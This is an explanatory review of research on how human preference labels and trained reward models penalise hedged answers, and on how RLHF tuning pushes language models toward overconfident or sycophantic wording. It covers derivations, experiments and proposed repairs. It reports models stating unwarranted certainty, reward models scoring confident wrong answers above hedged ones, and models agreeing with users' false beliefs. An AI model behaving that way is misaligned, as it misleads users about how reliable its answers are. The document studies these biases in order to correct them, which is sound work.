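Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against hedges in the preference labels used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The labels came from four datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of web-assisted answers, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dataset, and "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise". They measured how often hedges and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in the texts that raters chose and in those they rejected.

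| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain emphatic wording | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedged and emphatic wording were both more common in texts that raters rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters have a bias against uncertainty but no matching preference for emphatic claims.

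The differences are small. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so these figures imply that raters rejected about 53% of the texts with a hedge and about 52% of those with emphatic wording, compared with 50% of all texts.

Raters may also have rejected hedged texts more often because those texts were less accurate. In another part of the study, Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, using 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express its certainty. Answers with emphatic wording were right 53% of the time, and answers with hedges 32%. If hedged texts in the preference data were also less accurate, a rater who checked every fact and ignored tone would still have rejected them more often. Zhou and colleagues did not compare chosen and rejected texts of equal accuracy, so they cannot tell whether raters were responding to the hedges or to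 the lower accuracy.

Some of the labels may not reflect human judgement. Judging by its name, the "Synthetic" dataset was probably produced at least partly by a program, and the percentages appear to combine all four datasets. Hedges in the summaries are also hard to interpret, since a summary may contain "probably" only because the original text did.

The reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedges much more than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, paired with the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons. But raters chose plain texts over hedged ones only slightly more often than not. Even if "9% less often" means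 they chose the plain text in 54.5% of pairs and the hedged one in 45.5%, a gap of 0.18 points would reproduce their choices.

Reward models can score unfamiliar text erratically, and an answer that stops before naming the city is unlike the texts raters normally compare. The result therefore doesn't show that the reward model made the raters' bias about 30 times larger. It also comes from a single reward model from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

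Zhou and colleagues also compared language models at different stages of training. When prompted in the same way, the base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases. Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between base and chat versions.

This seems odd if raters don't favour emphatic wording, but most of the prompts asked the model to express its certainty, which discouraged a plain answer. If emphatic wording scored higher than hedges, training would have pushed the model towards emphatic phrases even though plain text scored highest. This is only a possible explanation, since the developers of GPT-3 and Llama 2 did not use OpenAssistant's reward model.

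### What users do with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to hedges when they use a model. They showed 25 people in the United States 106 questions about little-known capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's answer. Participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after both emphatic openings and plain ones such as "The answer is." After a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. An answer without hedges can therefore sound confident even if its wording isn't emphatic.

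Relying on an answer is different from rating it highly. Someone who reads "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" and then checks an atlas may still think the answer was appropriately cautious.

In a second set of experiments, participants played 50 rounds and saw after each one whether they had decided well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead scored nothing. When the AI used emphatic wording for correct answers and hedges for wrong ones, participants soon learned to use these signals and made the right decision 97% of the time.

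The AI's early overconfidence did lasting harm to participants' decisions. In one version of the experiment, the AI gave five wrong answers in emphatic wording during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision in 76% of those rounds and in 86% of the remaining 30, although the AI's wording matched its accuracy by then. In another version, the AI hedged five correct answers. Participants did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. Each version began with only 25 people, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried but were misled by the wording.

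Other experiments with language models suggest that the form of the hedge matters. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which first-person hedges in a model's answers to search questions lowered people's confidence in those answers and their willingness to act on them, but made people's own answers more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes another experiment, in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than underconfident or overconfident wording.

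In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns on which an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of the correct, unhedged turns fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A real model's uncertainty does not exactly match its errors. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the wrong turns it had hedged and by 18.4 points on correct turns overall. Neither change was statistically significant, and the hedges did not clearly help people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

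Showing uncertainty doesn't always reduce trust by much. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a model's answers without uncertainty information with three versions that showed uncertainty at different levels of detail. Average confidence in the model was 3.58 without the information and between 3.44 and 3.62 with it.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how well raters correct for tone by checking the facts. They had five language models answer how-to questions, summarise news articles and write product descriptions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive in some outputs, and cautious and uncertain in others. One group of online workers rated overall quality, a second looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive the outputs were.

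The researchers told the second group to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, and checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows how often each found a factual error, excluding outputs where the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Online workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found errors less than a third as often in assertive outputs as in cautious ones, but the researchers found them about twice as often in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones.

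The researchers' percentages come from small samples. The percentage for cautious outputs is consistent with six errors in 48 outputs, and the one for assertive outputs with 14 in 57, so the assertive outputs may not really have been less accurate. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their checks. But that influence would have to be large to explain why they found errors in assertive outputs about 11 times as often as the workers did.

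Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an output seemed and its overall quality score. This is weaker evidence that raters reward tone, because better answers may sound more assertive. The instruction to sound cautious also told the model to respond as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and it raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When a user asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater would be right to score that answer low whatever its tone.

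Factual errors had only a small effect on overall quality scores. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's text mattered much less. Raters who had just checked an output for errors gave scores that matched those errors more closely, so the task can affect how much weight raters give to accuracy.

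Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2, the only model they identify as trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

Length can affect people's confidence as well. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Users generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025), Steyvers uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between what models know and what people think the models know. The gap narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

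Length may also partly explain why raters seem to score cautious answers lower. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, cautious outputs tended to be shorter, and raters generally preferred longer outputs until repetition became a problem.

### Which hedges raters penalise

The evidence that hedging lowers ratings is strongest for hedges in which the speaker admits not knowing, such as "I am not sure, but". These lowered ratings of human advisers in the sports studies and confidence in a model's answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. "Probably" also lowered ratings of advisers, but participants in the sports studies did not penalise advisers merely for giving a numerical probability. If raters of AI answers behave the same way, they will probably accept "there is a 70% chance of a cut" more readily than "I'm not sure, but I think the bank will cut", though they may still prefer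 an answer that gives 95%.

Some raters may prefer more cautious forecasts. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, the students who most enjoyed thinking hard tended to have a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser, so choosing thoughtful raters is not a reliable way to avoid rewarding overconfidence. Instructions may also shift raters towards hedged answers, as OpenAI's researchers suspected with InstructGPT.

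The size of the penalty for hedging is less clear. The blog post on the 2018 studies quotes Gaertig and Simmons calling the effect of "I am not sure" large, but their participants judged people, not AI answers. In the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters rejected hedged texts only about three percentage points more often than texts in general, and some of that gap may reflect differences in accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found a much larger fall in acceptance, of 25 points, but people were right to reject those turns.

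A direct test would ask raters to choose between two versions of the same answer that differ only in a hedge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used a similar method, mainly to test AI judges. The researchers had a language model add hedges or emphatic phrases to existing answers, leaving the rest of the content largely unchanged. They also recruited nine people to evaluate answers, but split them into three groups and showed each group only one version, so no one had to choose between a hedged answer and a confident one. Such a small test could also miss a penalty for hedging of a few percentage points.

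## What a reward model learns from ratings that depend on luck

Suppose every rater knows how a question turned out and chooses the forecast that came closer. Real raters are less consistent, but the experiments on outcome bias suggest that many tend to choose this way, and the simple case shows what a reward model would learn from them.

Let q be the chance of the event given everything anyone could know beforehand, and let p be the probability that an answer states. Let F(p) be the share of rival answers that state less than p. If the event happens, the higher forecast is closer, so the answer beats a share F(p) of its rivals. If the event does not happen, the lower forecast is closer, and the answer beats the other 1 − F(p). Its overall share of wins is

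q × F(p) + (1 − q) × (1 − F(p)) = 1 − q + (2q − 1)F(p)

When q is above one half, 2q − 1 is positive, so the share of wins rises with p and is highest at p = 1. The honest forecast, p = q, has no special advantage. When q is below one half, the share falls as p rises and is highest at p = 0. All forecasts do equally well only when q is exactly one half.

In the central bank example, q is 0.7. If rival forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a forecast of 70% wins 58% of its comparisons, one of 95% wins 68%, and one of 100% wins 70%.

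The 95% answer wins 70% of the time when compared with only the 70% answer, even though its expected Brier score is worse (0.2725 against 0.21). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The reward model learns to predict this gap from the text because its input doesn't include the outcome.

That 70% is an average over many similar questions. A single question resolves only once, so a hundred raters who compare the two answers after the same rate cut will all choose the 95% one. Adding more questions, rather than more raters, reveals the 30% of cases in which the bank holds its rate.

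The reward model doesn't have to estimate q for each question either. Suppose the two answers in each pair favour the same side, and this side proves right 70% of the time across the dataset. The more confident answer then wins 70% of comparisons, and the reward model can learn a general rule that more confident answers are better. If the favoured side were right less than half the time, the more cautious answer would usually win.

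So the better a language model is at picking the likelier side, the more strongly these labels reward exaggeration. But exaggerating also does less harm. Claiming certainty instead of stating the true chance, q, worsens the expected Brier score by (1 − q)², which is 0.09 when q is 70% but only 0.0025 when q is 95%.

### Choices leave out the size of an error

A rater who privately calculated Brier scores would produce the same labels. The 95% answer scores better by 0.0875 when the bank cuts its rate and worse by 0.4125 when it holds. It therefore scores worse on average, since 0.7 × 0.0875 − 0.3 × 0.4125 = −0.0625. But each label shows only which answer scored better, so a small win counts as much as a large loss.

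Other proper scoring rules lead to the same choices, because they all give the higher forecast a better score when the event happens and a worse one when it doesn't. A 95% forecast gets a better Brier score on average than a 70% forecast only if the true chance is above 82.5%, halfway between them. If we instead count how often each forecast is chosen, the 95% forecast ranks higher whenever the true chance is above 50%.

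Raters do not notice every difference, so suppose their choices are noisy. The chance that a rater chooses the 95% answer now depends on its Brier advantage, meaning how much better its score was than the other answer's:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × advantage))

The number b measures how strongly raters respond to the advantage. If b is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they always choose the answer with the better score.

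| b | 95% answer wins after a cut | 95% answer wins after a hold | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 11% | 46% |
| 10 | 71% | 2% | 50% |
| 20 | 85% | under 0.1% | 60% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Noisier raters, those with a small b, rank the two answers correctly, but sharper raters reverse the ranking. When b is small, the chance of winning changes roughly in proportion to the advantage, so the large loss after a hold counts for much more than the small gain after a cut. As b grows, the size of the loss stops mattering. At b = 10 the 95% answer already loses 98% of comparisons after a hold, so raising b further can barely increase its losses there, but can still raise its share of wins after a cut from 71% toward 100%.

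Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, trace a similar loss to the same curve. They study people who want different things and make noisy choices between answers, based on how useful each answer is to them on a scale from 0 to 1. If the chance of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with its usefulness, averaging the choices would recover average usefulness. Because the relationship is curved, some loss is unavoidable, and it grows with b. At b = 10, in some situations, any method that gets one comparison from each person achieves at most a fifth of the best possible average usefulness. Those are worst cases, and the loss on ordinary data may be far smaller.

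### Advice that usually works

Advice without a stated probability has the same problem. Suppose a user asks how to update some software. One answer is to back up the files first, and we count its result as 0. Another is to skip the backup, which saves time in 90% of cases (+1) and destroys files in the other 10% (−20). Skipping the backup is worth −1.1 on average, but it beats the safe answer in 90% of comparisons, so its learned reward is higher by ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

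The error in this example arises even though each user truthfully reports which advice would have served them better, because the label doesn't record that a few of them lost their files. The same error can also penalize a risk worth taking. Advice with a 10% chance of +20 and a 90% chance of −1 is worth +1.1 on average, but it loses to doing nothing in nine comparisons out of ten.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

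*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Its examples include who the rater is and which instructions the rater followed. An outcome that only the rater knows also fits this definition.

They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates a point for each rival a voter ranks below them. The share of wins calculated at the start of this section is a forecast's Borda count.

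One of their examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a few need that information badly. The Borda count follows the majority's mild preference, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, just as it would learn to skip the backup.

In a small simulation, each option with an average value below 0.8 always had that value, while each option above 0.8 was worth either twice its average or nothing, with equal chances. The learned scores followed the Borda count rather than the average value. An option worth 0.9 on average wins only about half its comparisons, while an option with a fixed value of 0.79 wins about 89%.

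The Borda result assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. Suppose instead that raters compare 95% forecasts only with 20% forecasts, but compare 70% with 50% and 50% with 20%. The higher forecast still wins 70% of the time in each pairing. But the reward model places the 70% forecast two steps of 0.85 above the 20% forecast and the 95% forecast only one step above it, so it prefers 70%. This preference results from which forecasts were paired and doesn't show that the labels reward honesty. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* reports a simulation with uneven pairings in which the fitted order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 conditions.

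Even when raters compare every pair equally often, the size of the reward gap depends on which answers they compare. If a 100% forecast is added to the 70% and 95% ones, the higher forecast wins 70% of the time in all three pairings. A reward gap of 0.85 between neighboring forecasts would fit the two neighboring pairs, but it would imply that the 100% forecast beats the 70% one in 84% of comparisons. No set of scores fits all three results, so the best fit has gaps of about 0.58, which still gives bolder forecasts higher rewards.

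### When luck averages out

Luck can be harmless noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if luck affects each answer independently and in the same way, a reward model ranks answers by their average value, except under some unusual patterns of luck. Suppose one way of fixing a boiler is worth one point more than another, and luck adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each result. The better fix wins 76% of comparisons. If the standard deviation is 3, it wins 59%, and the gap between their learned rewards shrinks from 1.15 to 0.38. The better fix still ranks higher, and more labels make its lead clearer.

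The backup example violates this condition because only the risky advice depends on luck, and its outcomes are skewed. Skipping the backup turns out 2.1 points better than its average nine times in ten and 18.9 points worse once in ten. Forecasts also violate the condition, because the same event determines how well both answers do and the bolder answer loses more if it is wrong. In these cases, more labels only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

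Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons affected by hidden context, however many comparisons it has. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a related result about choosing between whole models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Some changes to a model fix a factual error on one prompt but worsen the style on another, and choices alone do not show which effect matters more.

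Still, a developer who knows exactly how raters choose can sometimes learn more from their choices. If raters always pick the forecast closer to the outcome, the higher forecast wins 70% of the time because the event happens 70% of the time, so the labels contain the right probability. The Bradley-Terry formula wrongly converts that probability into a measure of how much better the higher forecast is.

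*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* tested this difference in a simulation of a robot arm pushing a cube past another object. A small language model started out assigning accurate probabilities to 12 possible outcomes of each push. A program then judged which of two candidate outcomes was closer to what happened.

Bradley-Terry training on these judgements moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated conditions. A formula that accounted for the judge's rule put at most 1.4 points there when applied to the same judgements. With Bradley-Terry, the misplaced probability rose from about 33 points with 16 comparisons per condition to between 38 and 43 points with 64 or more.

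The model became too spread out rather than too confident, because the judge could prefer an outcome that never happens if it was closer to the truth than its rival. The experiment therefore supports the claim that truthful comparisons can make accurate probabilities less accurate. It did not test the push towards 100%, because the judge compared outcomes rather than stated probabilities.

### Forecasting contests

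The same problem arises in forecasting contests. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who are scored by a proper scoring rule but also care about beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe. A well-calibrated forecaster who does this looks overconfident, although readers who know about the incentive can correct for it.

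In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. The forecaster with the better score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster instead reports more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

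Some contestants plan around their rivals. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modelled both the games and what other people were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A preference label is like the prize in a contest with two entries. A language model doesn't need to plan as Landgraf did, because training makes the kinds of answers that won in the past more likely.

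Larger contests strengthen the incentive to exaggerate. According to *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), when enough forecasters compete for one prize and each responds as well as possible to the others, they all claim certainty. Each picks an outcome at random, with probability close to its true chance, and puts 100% on it. The winner is then whoever got lucky, and a reader can't correct for the exaggeration, because the winning forecast is 100% whether the true chance was 60% or 95%. Developers who ask raters to rank nine answers at once could create a similar incentive if the raters know the outcome.

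Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty the strictly best policy for forecasters. They propose instead a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning increases linearly with their score.

With two forecasters and the Brier score, each forecaster's chance of winning is 50% plus half their score advantage over the other. The 95% answer would win 54.4% of the time after a rate cut and 29.4% after a hold, or 46.9% overall. The honest answer is now ahead, for the same reason as with noisy raters. But the lottery makes each label little better than a coin toss, so it would take about 1,000 comparisons for the 3.1-point difference from an even split to reach two standard errors.

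### How tuning magnifies a small preference

Raters who never learn the outcome can still prefer a confident tone. If two answers have the same content and raters choose the more confident wording 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which seems small.

The penalty that preference tuning subtracts from the reward is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives the standard solution, in which the tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to

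(starting probability) × exp(reward / β)

Tuning multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(reward gap / β). If β is 0.1, the 60% preference multiplies the odds of confident wording by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used confident wording in 10% of its answers before tuning would use it in 87% afterward, and one that started at 50% would reach 98%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives the same multiplier for biases that depend on the state a rater is in.

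With β at 0.1, the 70% preference for the lucky answer would multiply the odds by about 4,800. That value is realistic, since Turtel and colleagues used it for the corresponding setting in direct preference optimisation. But the result is very sensitive to β. With β at 0.2, the 60% preference multiplies the odds by 7.6, and with β at 1 it multiplies them by only 1.5, which would reproduce the raters' 60% if the starting model used both wordings equally often. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can't judge the strength of the penalty from β alone.

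The figure of 58 describes the ideal end point of training. Real training usually stops earlier, and a real language model may be unable to change its tone without changing other things. The calculation also assumes that the two wordings differ in nothing else that affects the reward. If the confident answers also tended to contain more errors, and the reward model detected them, the gap would shrink or reverse.

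In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study the same kind of amplification in sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, under this solution, tuning increases a behaviour when answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than answers that don't. With a strong penalty, this amounts to comparing average rewards. With a weak penalty, a few answers with extremely high rewards can decide the result. The size of the change also depends on the starting model, because tuning has little to amplify if that model almost never shows the behaviour.

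In one experiment, researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

They then generated several fresh answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and rarer on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the effect but does not test the exact multiplier, and the trait studied was agreement rather than confidence.

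### When the assumptions fail

The 70% figure applies when every rater knows the outcome and judges by nothing else. Suppose only a fifth of raters know it and the rest choose at random. The 95% answer then wins 54% of comparisons, and tuning with β = 0.1 still multiplies its odds by about five. But if the other raters read the reasons and choose the 70% answer 60% of the time, the 95% answer wins only 46%, and tuning divides its odds by about five. A small difference in how carefully raters read can reverse what the model learns.

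The derivation also assumes that both answers rest on the same evidence. A bolder forecast may come from a better argument, and then it deserves some of its wins. Such labels could teach the reward model to recognise good arguments. But among answers with equally good arguments, it would still learn to prefer overstated forecasts, because the forecast closer to the outcome wins there too.

If the reward model has information about how a question turned out, perhaps from news reports in its training data, it can reward forecasts for matching that outcome rather than for being bold. It may then predict raters' choices very well on old questions, but what it has learned won't help it score forecasts of events that haven't happened yet.

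Exaggeration also does little harm if most events are nearly certain or the model starts out too cautious. That may explain why forecasts by both Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 improved when Turtel and colleagues trained them on pairs ranked by closeness to the outcome. The researchers gathered news from two weeks before each question resolved, when some of the outcomes may already have been fairly clear. The DeepSeek model's average Brier score fell from 0.212 to 0.197. Its share of very good forecasts rose from 23% to 33%, and its share of very bad ones from 7.5% to 8.5%.

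Selecting examples by their results can cause the same problem without any pairwise labels. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), researchers trained GPT-4 on its own forecasts, keeping only those with a better Brier score than the human crowd's. Suppose the crowd correctly says 70% and the model produces one forecast of 55% and one of 85%. The researchers would keep the 85% forecast when the event happened and the 55% forecast when it didn't, so the forecasts they kept would average 76%. To limit the overconfidence this could cause, they discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast.

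## How trained reward models and AI judges treat uncertainty and luck

Trained reward models penalise hedges far more consistently than human raters seem to. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found a large penalty for hedges in an older reward model, but it scored only the opening words of answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on complete answers. Four were recent, including one that led RewardBench2, a public ranking of reward models, and the fifth was a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project.

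The test used multiple-choice questions on school maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer came in a direct form, which began "The answer is", and a hedged form, which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

Fein and colleagues propose that an unbiased reward model with some ability at the task should rank four kinds of answer from best to worst, with ties allowed: correct, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong. Hedging should lower a correct answer's score little or not at all, and it should raise a wrong answer's score.

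The reward models usually scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. On school maths, the top-ranked model scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of cases. The one exception was an AllenAI model, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on one set of general questions.

Hedging only the correct answer also made the models pick it over a wrong one less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. On school maths, the leading model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

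The leading reward model favoured direct answers both when it could identify the right answer, which might be reasonable, and when it could not. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, it preferred the direct form of the correct answer on 99.7% of the questions it got right without hedges and on 98.6% of those it got wrong.

These percentages measure how often one answer scored higher than the other, but not by how much. Preference tuning responds to the size of the gap, so we can't infer from them how strongly a language model trained on these rewards would avoid hedging.

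### Removing the hedge from the reward

Fein and colleagues also propose a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model turns an answer into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the reward from the final list. The researchers collected these lists for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that separates hedged answers from direct ones.

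They scaled this direction to a length of one and called it p. For a new answer with activations h, the repaired model uses

h − (p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedge direction. Subtracting that part leaves everything else as it was.

Suppose a reward model had only two activations, and the second measured hedging. A direct answer might give (3, 0) and its hedged version (3, 4). If the reward is twice the first number minus the second, the answers score 6 and 2. The repair sets the second number to zero, so both answers score 6. Real models have thousands of activations, and the direction that separates hedged from direct answers may also carry useful information.

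The table shows the effect on each model. The first two columns of figures are unweighted averages over the four question sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one, before | After repair | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B (led the ranking) | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
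| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |

The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but even without hedges it picked the correct answer only about half the time.

The repair made the leading model's preference for direct answers depend on whether its other information supported the answer. On MMLU, it now scored the direct form of the correct answer above the hedged form on 65.4% of the questions it could answer and 33.7% of those it couldn't. The repair didn't work everywhere, as Skywork-Qwen-8B still scored the direct form higher on 60.8% of the school maths questions it got wrong.

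The hedge repair didn't reduce general performance, as average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% both before and after it. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty was expressed in RewardBench2 answers on which the original and repaired models disagreed. The answers that the repaired models preferred expressed more uncertainty. The repair therefore carries over to unfamiliar text, but this check doesn't show that the extra hedges were warranted.

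The same method was less reliable for stated levels of confidence. The researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the level a reward model scored highest correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. A developer would have to choose how much to remove for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

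Corrections can also overshoot. Developers had curated the training data of the newer models to stop them from favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues found that these models penalised length instead. The AllenAI model preferred a concise correct answer to a wrong one 81.2% of the time, but a long-winded correct answer only 56.2%. Some biases also don't lie along a single direction. When the researchers tried to stop reward models from agreeing with users who were wrong, the models also agreed less with users who were right.

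Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the repaired rewards, so we don't know whether such a model would hedge when it should.

### Does the ranking suit forecasts?

The proposed ranking works best when a question has a settled answer. Before a bank decides whether to cut its rate, neither "the bank will cut" nor "I think the bank will cut" is correct. If the bank then cuts, the ranking puts the prediction without "I think" first, even if it was a lucky guess.

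If the chance of a cut was 70%, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on labels that follow this ranking would learn to score the flat prediction higher, just as it learns to score a 95% forecast above a 70% one.

A milder version of the problem affects questions with known answers. A hedge lets the reader see how confident the answering model was. If two models correctly guess that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott, the one that states it flatly would outrank the one that labels it a guess.

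The ranking could still encourage honesty if the rewards had suitable sizes. Suppose a direct answer scores *a* points more than a hedged one when it is right, and *b* points less when it is wrong. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, answering directly gives a higher expected reward only when *q* × *a* > (1 − *q*) × *b*, or *q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*). The model should therefore drop the hedge when it is more than 50% sure if *a* and *b* are equal, and more than 75% sure if *b* is three times *a*. The ranking doesn't determine this threshold because it gives only the order of the four rewards, not their sizes.

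This objection doesn't undermine the main finding. All the questions in the experiment had known answers, and a reward model that scores a wrong answer higher because it sounds confident is hard to defend.

### Confidence scores attached to answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had earlier found a similar bias using numerical confidence scores. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, with one answer in each pair known to be better. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

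When two copies of the same answer differed only in their scores, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score. That is reasonable for a good answer, but the models also did it for the worse answer in each pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

Leng and colleagues then compared language models before and after preference tuning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the untuned models gave a range of confidence scores, while the tuned ones mostly gave scores near the top. This happened with both proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation. The comparison doesn't show that the reward model's bias was the cause, since tuning changes many things at once.

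Their training experiments come closer to showing a cause. In ordinary PPO training of Llama3-8B, no prompt asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no chance to reward requested scores. In a second run, they used the same reward model but asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They tested both resulting models on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning. The model from the second run had a higher expected calibration error than the one from ordinary PPO in nine of the 12 tests.

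It also made the scores less informative. On CommonsenseQA, a correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one only 51% of the time, counting ties as half. Giving every answer the same score would yield 50%. This is the result to expect from a reward model that always favours high scores.

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to training. The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. It takes each labelled pair and makes four versions: the chosen answer with high and low confidence, and the rejected answer with high and low confidence. The reward model then trains on the loss

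−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where r is the reward and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, which turns a reward gap into a probability. The loss falls when the reward model favours high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

The second change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward r for what remains, and then adjusts it:

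adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

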